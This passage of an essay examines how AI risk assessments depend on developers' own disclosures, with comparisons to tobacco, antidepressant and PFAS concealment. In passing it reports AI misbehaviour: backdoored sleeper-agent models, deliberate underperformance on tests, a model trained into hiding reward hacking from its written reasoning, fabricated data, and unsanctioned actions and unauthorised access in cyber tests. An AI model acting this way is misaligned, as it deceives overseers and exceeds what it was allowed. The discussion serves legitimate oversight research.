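### Reasons to use company sources

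An assessment that left out every industry-affiliated reference would avoid these problems, but it would have little to report about the newest models, misuse that only a provider can see, or the safeguards that companies apply. For the Safety Report, which concentrates on risks at the frontier, this would defeat much of its purpose.

A company is also the best source for some facts. Google's own document, for example, is enough to establish whether Google adopted a particular safety policy. Sources marked with an asterisk are not necessarily favourable to the industry. One of them is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers and others trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Outsiders can try the same method on open-weight models.

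How far to trust a company source depends on the claim. A company's statement about its own decision needs little support. A test score needs details of how the testers obtained it, and a judgement that a model is safe needs evidence that someone without a stake in the answer can examine. The same system card may contain all three kinds of claim, but the asterisk that marks it as a company source does not distinguish between them. Assessors could do so in the text by writing "Anthropic decided", "Anthropic measured" or "Anthropic judges".

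### The IPCC's rule on grey literature

Relying on grey literature led to an error in the IPCC's 2007 climate assessment, which stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had no sound scientific basis for it. The IPCC acknowledged the error in 2010 and then revised its procedures.

Under the revised rule, authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but they have an extra responsibility to ensure that these sources are valid and of good quality. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are not acceptable. If a source is not publicly available, authors have to provide a copy that reviewers can request.

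Applying the ban on blogs to the Safety Report would do more harm than good. It would exclude posts in which METR explains its experiments in detail and a post on Microsoft's security blog, but allow a model card with little detail because the company issued it as a report. AI researchers often publish serious work as web posts, so format is a poor guide to quality.

The duty to ensure validity would be far more demanding. Before citing a test result from a system card, a writer would want details of the elicitation and would ideally read some of the transcripts. If the developer has not published these details, the writer would have to ask for them, leave the result out or tell readers that nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The Safety Report's founding rules on source quality are similar but weaker.

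The IPCC's provision on access would change little for AI assessments. It covers documents that are not public, and a system card is public. Outsiders lack the evidence behind the card, which the rule does not require authors to obtain. Climate scientists can often test a claim in a company or government report against public measurements, so access to the document may be enough for them. An AI assessor could comply fully with the rule and still be unable to check the most important results.

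### Companies as reviewers

Companies also influence the assessments by commenting on drafts. The first full edition of the Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, lists 14 companies as reviewers, and the 2026 edition lists 18. Eleven companies reviewed both. OpenAI is only on the 2026 list, even though the 2025 edition includes some of its test results. OpenAI announced these results, for its new model o3, after the writing period ended, and Bengio added a note about them. He attributed the results to OpenAI and warned that there was no public information yet about how the model performed in real use.

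The reviewers do not represent every developer. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is among the 2026 reviewers, even though the 2026 edition uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent as examples. Elon Musk's company xAI is not listed as a reviewer of either edition.

The best reason to have companies review an assessment is that they can quickly spot errors, such as a misread chart or a confusion between two versions of a model. But when a developer objects to the interpretation of a test it ran itself, it is both the source of the evidence and the only reviewer who can see all of it. The writers then have no independent way to decide whether the objection is fair.

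There is no sign that companies used their reviews to soften the 2026 edition. But Bengio and colleagues do not mention publishing the comments or replies when they describe the review process. The edition also thanks dozens of informal reviewers without naming their employers, and at least two, Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, work for Google. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can look up what changes a company asked for and whether the authors agreed.

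## Whether reliance on developers makes AI risk look larger or smaller

Counting company sources shows how much assessors depend on developers, but not whether that dependence makes AI risk look larger or smaller. Some critics of the AI industry think companies hide bad news, while others think they exaggerate danger to impress investors or shape the law. Both groups start from the fact that outsiders cannot check what developers publish, but the first advises assessors to worry more than the company does, and the second advises them to worry less.

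### The argument that risk looks smaller

This argument has four premises:

1. Developers hold evidence about their models that nobody else can see.
2. An alarming result costs a developer something, such as a delayed launch, stricter safeguards or trouble with a regulator.
3. The developer decides which tests to run, how hard to try and what to publish.
4. Assessors can cite only what is public.

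If all four are true, alarming evidence is less likely than reassuring evidence to reach an assessment. This can happen without anyone lying, because a developer can leave a result out, test too weakly for a dangerous ability to appear, or not test for it at all.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." A group of academics whom California's governor asked for advice reached a milder version of this view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report found "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. Researchers have also found that studies paid for by drug and tobacco companies tended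 to favour their sponsors.

Weak testing worries some specialists more than concealment does. Developers publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. METR (2026) raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the results. A model might also score badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

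The second premise is the easiest to attack, because alarming results can also be good for business.

### The argument that risk looks larger

Developers may benefit from reporting that their models have dangerous abilities. A developer that announces a model able to break into well-defended computers is also advertising an extremely good programming tool. Investors and customers may reward the claim, and newspapers will certainly print it. Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so it has an unusually direct interest in appearing to be ahead.

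A second possible reward for exaggerating risk is favorable regulation. Rules written to prevent catastrophe may be harder to follow for a small company, or for one that gives its models away, than for a large developer that already has a safety department. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. As in the opposing argument, outsiders cannot check the claim, so a developer risks little by exaggerating.

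David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The computer scientist Andrew Ng had made a similar accusation in 2023, saying that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

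Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered this kind of suspicion in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He listed steps he described as "commercially costly to us", among them strict biological filters and the delayed release of the Mythos model. Such steps are better evidence than words, because a company that did not believe in a danger would have less reason to spend money preventing it. But outsiders cannot easily see the cost either. They would struggle to tell whether a company delayed a model for safety or because it lacked the chips to serve it. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz does not think any of them was a scheme, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

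The argument that companies publicize risks to increase sales explains only some kinds of bad news. Saying that a model is frighteningly capable may help sales, but admitting that biological filters did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, or that a model sent a false tip to the police, does not. A company could therefore exaggerate what its models can do and, in the same document, understate how poorly it controls them.

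### What selective publication does to the numbers

Suppose a developer runs 20 internal tests and 6 of them, or 30%, give alarming results. Outsiders may see a quite different percentage, depending on which results the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | Alarming results published | All results published | Share outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Every reassuring result, half the alarming ones | 3 | 17 | 18% |
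| Every alarming result, half the reassuring ones | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Half of each | 3 | 10 | 30% |

The last row shows that withholding results does not by itself distort the share. Distortion comes from withholding one kind more than the other. If *a* is the fraction of alarming results that the developer publishes and *r* the fraction of reassuring ones, then

odds outsiders see = true odds × (*a* ÷ *r*).

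In this example, the true ratio of alarming to reassuring results is 6:14. If developers publish only half the alarming results, the published ratio halves to 3:14, and if they publish only half the reassuring ones, it doubles to 6:7.

An outsider who sees 3 alarming results out of 17 cannot work out the true share without knowing *a* and *r*. A count of all the tests run would help a lot. If the developer states that it ran 20, the reader knows that 3 results are missing and that the true share lies between 3 in 20 (15%) and 6 in 20 (30%). In the opposite case, 7 are missing and the true share lies between 30% and 65%.

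A count does not correct for weak testing. If poor elicitation makes two of the six dangerous abilities look harmless, the developer will have only 4 alarming results in 20. If it then withholds half of those, outsiders will see 2 in 18, or 11%. Even if everyone involved acted in good faith and the developer published everything, the resulting 20% would understate the danger.

For a government worried about catastrophe, it is worse if a developer hides alarming results than if it hides reassuring ones. Suppose a developer's tests find six problems. If it publishes all six but hides reassuring results, danger looks more common than it is, but readers learn of every problem. If it hides half the alarming results, readers miss three problems, one of which may be the worst.

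### Why silence is not enough of a warning

Economic theory gives some reason to hope that readers can correct for selective disclosure themselves. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know how good their product is and may withhold that information, but cannot lie about it. Both papers find that these sellers tend to disclose what they know, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

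If many developers run the same test and their scores are spread evenly from 0 (safe) to 100 (very dangerous), a sensible reader who sees no results will assume that each developer scored the average, 50. Developers that scored below 50 then look worse than they are, so they publish. Only scores above 50 are still hidden, so the reader assumes 75 for each silent developer. Those between 50 and 75 then publish too, and the assumption rises to 87.5. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing, and the reader assumes the worst of any developer that stays silent.

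Readers cannot fairly assume the worst about a silent developer if they do not know whether it has a score to hide. Ronald Dye explained why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that only half the developers ran the test, and that those that did not are no more or less dangerous on average. A silent developer may then have a terrible score or no score at all.

In this example, developers publish scores below about 59 and hide the rest. The cut-off must equal the average danger among all silent developers, because a developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent. If *t* is the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, this gives *t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0, so *t* is about 0.59. About 41% of the developers that ran the test hide their scores. The reader assumes that each silent developer would score 59, but the hidden scores average 79. If nine in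 ten developers had run the test, the cut-off would rise to 76 and only 24% of those that ran it would hide their scores.

AI disclosure is much closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's, because readers of a system card usually do not know which tests the developer ran and abandoned. Anthropic at least told readers that it had left out test results for Claude Haiku 4.5. If it had not mentioned the test, they would not have known to ask about it.

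Silence is even harder to interpret for two other reasons. In Dye's model, developers cannot choose whether they have a score, but real developers can decide not to run a test, and this is more attractive when readers judge silence leniently. The original argument also assumes that every seller wants to look good in the same way. A developer that wants regulators to think its model is safe and investors to think it is astonishing may have reasons to hide either a high score or a low one.

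### Comparisons of public and private evidence

A good way to find the direction of the bias is to show someone who has seen the public evidence what the company withheld, and see which way their opinion moves. METR came fairly close to this when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and examined its claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

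Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

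Here the withheld material made the risk look worse, but it concerned one safeguard at one company and did not overturn the overall rating. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It made no cuts, which is to its credit, but the veto indirectly recreates Dye's problem, because when no review appears, readers cannot tell whether the company blocked one or nobody wrote one.

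In a second case, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. The private version of the report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

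The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence contained nothing false, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own staff had that the threshold had not yet been reached.

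This case also counts against the simplest version of the argument that developers inflate their claims. A doubled pace of research is the sort of claim that would excite investors, but Anthropic published the more modest wording.

Evidence that developers withhold may suggest either higher or lower risk. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it was not necessarily all bad news. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

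### Google's training error

In October 2026 Google described a case in which its own measurements were too optimistic. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published alongside the model, discusses a training run that used a penalty to discourage shortcuts such as reward hacking. Google accidentally also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a problem.

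Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. The training had partly taught the model not to write about what it was doing. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

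The error supports the argument that reliance on developers makes risk look smaller, but not the argument's claim about motives. Google withheld nothing and gained nothing from the mistake. Training had made its measure unreliable, so an assessor who received the complete count of shortcuts the model admitted would have been misled too. Google caught the problem because it also measured the shortcuts the model did not mention. Other developers face the same hazard. Mowshowitz lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the practices that Anthropic disclosed in its August report.

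### Disputes over alarming claims

AI companies have been warning about their own models for years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it was concerned about malicious use. That August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger of mass-produced text was real, but OpenAI had overestimated how much GPT-2 would add to it, or at least how soon.

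The dispute over AI-assisted cyberattacks is harder to settle. In its November 2025 report on the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage, Anthropic said that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who was alarmed by the report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had not published technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses or malicious files, which other defenders could have compared with their own records.

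Beaumont's complaint is more useful than LeCun's because Beaumont names the evidence that would settle part of the question. LeCun questioned Anthropic's motives, but a company with a bad motive can still tell the truth. LeCun also worked for a competitor that released open-weight models. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which hindered the attackers. A pure advertisement would have left that out, but its inclusion doesn't allow outsiders to check the 80 to 90% figure.

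Security companies can have the same incentive. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security said about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Beaumont and other specialists ridiculed the figure, and MIT took the paper down. Those specialists could judge the claim because they had handled many ransomware cases, but few people outside Anthropic have handled a case like the one it described.

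Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested the model within days. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

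Another test made Mythos look less exceptional. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave eight other models, including some small and cheap ones, the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the most prominent flaw. But AISLE had told them where to look, and finding the right place is most of the work in a large program. This result is compatible with the earlier one. Mythos was better than earlier models at long attacks, but some of the examples in Anthropic's announcement were weaker evidence of that than they seemed.

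### How the direction depends on the claim

**Capability** claims can overstate or understate what AI can do. Companies have a reason to advertise impressive results, and some scores have changed when outsiders repeated the tests. Measurements made outside companies can also exaggerate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete overstates AI's abilities, because in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the choice of tasks still affects the result.

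By contrast, frontier AI looks less advanced than it is when tests fail to draw out a model's full abilities or when developers keep models unreleased. The Mythos tests suggest that assessors should not dismiss a developer's alarming claim just because the developer profits from it. They can wait for an outside test if the model is public, but mostly cannot if it is unreleased, like Anthropic's Model 2.

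**Safeguards** probably look stronger than they are. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after its reviewers saw more, and Anthropic's February rating of biological and chemical risk proved too favourable once the company found the gap in its filters. Developers gain little by publicising weak safeguards and may attract attackers if they do. These are only two cases, both from a company that publishes more about its failures than most. But both support the same conclusion, and the inflation argument gives no reason to expect the opposite.

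When an incident involves a developer's own model misbehaving, public accounts are likely to be too few and too favourable to the developer. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the unauthorised access by its models as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms by Calvin that Mowshowitz quotes. It later walked the letter back. When criminals or spies misuse a model, the developer has more temptation to exaggerate, because it can present itself as the one that caught them.

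Outside testers can report incidents that do not depend on a developer's search of its own files. The UK institute gave the later Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Because the conditions were so unusual, this 21% rate does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But the institute knew how many runs there were and published the ones with unsanctioned actions, so neither *a* nor *r* is in doubt.

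Claims about benefits are the most likely to be inflated, since good news about usefulness pleases customers, investors and governments. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa contrasts this with METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The polls and METR's estimate measure different things, so the staff were not necessarily wrong. But a company that wanted to impress could have published the staff figure, and an assessor without METR's estimate might have repeated it as a measure of progress.

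Inflated benefits and overstated safeguards both make a model look better than it is to a government weighing risks against benefits.

### The effect of delay

Delay distorts an assessment even if a developer eventually publishes everything. Readers tend to treat an assessment as current, but its evidence describes models from some months earlier.

An assessment in February 2027 that relied on Anthropic's August report would describe models seven months old. At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, leading systems would by then be able to complete tasks two to three times as long. Delay therefore makes AI look less capable than it is, whatever the developer's motive.

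Delays in reporting incidents make the most recent months look calmer than they were. Anthropic overlooked a January 2026 intrusion until August, and it became public only in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An assessor counting January's incidents in June would have missed it. Epidemiologists can adjust for the same problem in the latest weeks of an outbreak because they know roughly how late reports arrive, but nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

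Interpretation can also lag behind disclosure. The UK institute reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August. Anthropic published its rating of misalignment risk ten days later, but on 9 September it was still only planning to assess the transcripts from the incident. It published that assessment on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report.

Delays in reporting can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. A weakness may already have been fixed by the time assessors describe it, or a defence may have failed since its last favourable test. Assessors cannot remove the lag, but they can give the test and publication dates next to each important result. Developers would first have to publish those dates, including the date a model went into use inside the company.

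## What company files revealed about tobacco, medicines and chemicals

Nobody outside the AI companies can yet compare what developers publish about risk with everything they know. In other industries, lawsuits, regulators and persistent requests have opened company files, and researchers have compared those files with what the companies published. They found that companies had withheld results, published only the favourable parts, hidden who wrote or paid for a study, and funded research to make a health risk look more doubtful than it was.

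### How the files came out

The tobacco archive is the largest. Whistleblowers circulated internal papers in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 the main American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with Minnesota, a health insurer and then the attorneys general of 46 states. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the settlements made millions of documents public. Lawsuits also produced the files on the chemicals behind Teflon and on the weedkiller Roundup. For medicines, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already held a much fuller record than the journals offered, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must submit its trials to the agency.

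A lawsuit archive is a selective sample. Lawyers for injured people look for documents that damage the company, and a company that hid nothing seldom ends up with an archive. Such files can prove that concealment happened, but not how often. The FDA's records are better for estimating how common it is because they include disappointing trials as well as successful ones.

### Results that companies did not publish

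PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, read all 39 documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, in an archive of internal files from the manufacturers 3M and DuPont, and compared them with the published science. Their search of the medical literature up to 2002 returned 595 papers, only 66 of them from before 1980.

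Warnings inside the companies began in 1961, when DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that low doses of chemicals used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers. A 1970 memo described C8, another chemical in Teflon production, as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 a company laboratory reported that two dogs had died two days after a single dose. A questionnaire on eight pregnancies among DuPont workers then recorded two babies with birth defects affecting the eyes or face. Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, but company researchers had also attributed eye changes in rat fetuses to C8. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. Its sample answers for employees included "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont."

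Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community. The gap was shorter for some harms, since published animal studies were reporting liver damage by the 1980s. But the public evidence on human illness, including kidney and testicular cancer, came only in 2011, from a scientific panel that a legal settlement required DuPont to fund. In this small archive, Gaber and colleagues found mainly "the production of silence" and little sign of campaigns to create doubt like those of the tobacco companies.

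American law already required chemical companies to report substantial risks. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took action against DuPont for failing to do so, and the company settled for $16.45 million in penalties and environmental projects. DuPont was earning about $1 billion a year from products that depended on the chemical.

In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany. The laboratory's coordinator sent findings to company executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. According to Bero, the laboratory did not publish its evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. It did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

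### Trials that looked better in print

Erick Turner and colleagues measured selective publication in 2008 by tracing the trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files to the medical journals. There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and the FDA had judged 38 of them positive, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants* recounts. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* gives the breakdown of what happened to them:

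| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. Unpublished trials explain only about half of this gap. If every article had matched the FDA's judgement, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have appeared positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials that the articles presented as successes but the FDA did not judge positive. A trial measures many outcomes, and an article can emphasise a favourable result on one of them even if the result on the main outcome, chosen in advance, was not favourable.

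Some proposals call for AI developers to list every test they run. A similar list of drug trials would have revealed the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials, but to identify the 11 misleading articles, readers would also have needed to know what each company had planned to measure.

Antidepressants looked 32% more effective in published trials than in the FDA's data, according to *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*. The gap varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts the FDA's figure for the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) 10% below the published one, and the figure for nefazodone 41% below it. The drugs still showed a benefit in the full data. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* and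 found that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared.

A journal article can also leave out details that readers need to check it. The clinical study report that a company prepares for regulators includes the trial's plan and detailed results, and can run to thousands of pages. These reports mattered in the dispute over oseltamivir (Tamiflu), an influenza drug that governments stockpiled partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. That belief relied heavily on a pooled analysis of ten company-funded trials, most of them unpublished. Reviewers for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the full reports and received them in 2013 after several years of public argument.

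Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) then based their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on the study reports and regulators' comments. They found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions.

The disagreement continued, but over narrower questions. By 2016 both sides accepted that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people, but they still disagreed about how it does so, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Observational studies suggested that it also reduces deaths among severely ill patients. Opening the files revealed what the randomised trials had found but could not settle this question, because the trials had not gathered the evidence needed to answer it.

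### Hidden authors

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, and concluded that the weedkiller posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 an email from an employee of Monsanto, which developed Roundup, became public through a lawsuit. The employee proposed that Monsanto write a new paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

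Scientists and officials kept citing the review, which carried no warning. Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. They asked the journal to retract it in July 2025, and it did so later that year. The email had been public for eight years by then, but the editor told Retraction Watch that he had received no complaint before theirs.

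The retraction notice is worded more cautiously than some of the commentary about it. It refers to "apparent contributions" by Monsanto employees and, in the passages Nestle (2026) reproduces, states that the authors "may have received" undisclosed payment. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgements made the company's involvement clear.

In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) demand that the journal reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories include university professors, staff of the chemical company Dow and several consultants. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers who saw those studies reached the same conclusion. They also point out that the European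 Food Safety Authority decided in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

These are good reasons not to treat the retraction as evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, but they are a weaker defence of the paper. A review depends on judgement about which studies deserve weight, so readers need to know whose judgement it was. One of the later reviews that Borgert and colleagues cite in support is under investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). That review was led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. A co-author defends the review's integrity, and Bayer notes that it openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

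Tobacco companies funded a study of Japanese couples to find evidence against an influential 1981 paper by Takeshi Hirayama, which had linked passive smoking to lung cancer. According to Bero, an industry law firm managed the project and a tobacco company scientist supervised it, but the only named author was an industry consultant. The article acknowledged the tobacco funding but not the roles of the law firm and the scientist. Years later Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, learned of the article and returned to the data he had kept. He found that the published analysis had left some of it out, and that including the missing data changed the conclusion.

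Naming an academic author does not guarantee that a trial was independent either. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academic authors enter the data into the study database without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

### Paying for doubt

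By the 1980s independent scientists were producing evidence about passive smoking. The tobacco industry could not keep this evidence secret, so it paid for competing research. Notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan for teams of scientists around the world who would review literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive".

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, scored the quality of 106 review articles and recorded whether their authors had links to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

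Authors with industry links were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% against 13%). The association held after Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, none of which predicted the conclusion. Their odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Bero paraphrases this as "about 90 times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. The study cannot show whether money changed the authors' minds or the industry chose people who already agreed with it. Either way, an assessor could not have removed the bias by excluding reviews that were of low quality or not peer reviewed.

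Tobacco companies also targeted the assessors. In 1988 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), began a large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer. Tobacco companies ran a multi-million-dollar campaign to stop the study or influence its results, using consultants to conceal their role, according to WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). In 1998 IARC reported a 16% higher risk of lung cancer for non-smokers married to smokers and a 17% higher risk for non-smokers exposed to smoke at work. Neither increase was statistically significant, which made it easier to misrepresent the study as proof of no effect.

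Four outside experts conducted the WHO inquiry, reading documents from the American lawsuits and interviewing a few people. They found that some tobacco consultants had held positions at WHO while the companies paid them, and that companies had secretly funded a temporary adviser to a WHO committee on pesticides. The companies also lobbied other UN agencies to resist WHO's tobacco policies. The experts could not always tell whether these efforts had worked. WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001) reports that their 58 recommendations included checking prospective advisers for conflicts of interest. The UN panel on AI already requires members to disclose such interests, but that only helps if they do so honestly.

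### How much sponsorship changes results

Tobacco is an extreme case. For medicines, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues gives a broader estimate of how industry sponsorship relates to findings. It pooled 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies and drew favourable conclusions about 34% more often.

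Bias may not explain all of the difference, because a company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when it expects the drug to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The study covered only highly cited trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations, so neither percentage describes trials in general.

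An assessor could reasonably expect some sponsorship bias in AI research, but should not use an estimate from medicine to correct for it. Drug companies want their products to look safe and effective, while AI developers can have incentives to make theirs look either more or less so.

### Counterparts among AI developers

AI developers withhold some results, as Anthropic did with test scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and with evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. In both cases readers knew that something was missing, whereas DuPont's workers did not. These omissions are not evidence that any developer has completely hidden a dangerous finding.

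Testing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, offers a closer parallel to selective reporting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions there before it released Llama 4. Because votes involve some luck, a company that tests many versions and shows only the best result will rank too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Anthropic's public statement about its pace of research is a milder example. It left out detail but did not present a negative result as positive, which some of the antidepressant articles did.

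Epoch AI also disclosed a developer's funding late. It did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems until December 2024, after it had announced the test and mathematicians had contributed to it. Ghostwriting of the kind in Monsanto's email remains only a possibility. Developers have less need for it because assessors already cite system cards published under the company's name.

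AI developers could likewise be secretly paying academics to question risks, as tobacco companies did, but this has not been documented. The Safety Report's asterisks would not reveal such payments. People at some AI companies have dismissed warnings about AI, but they did so openly.

### Where the comparison fails

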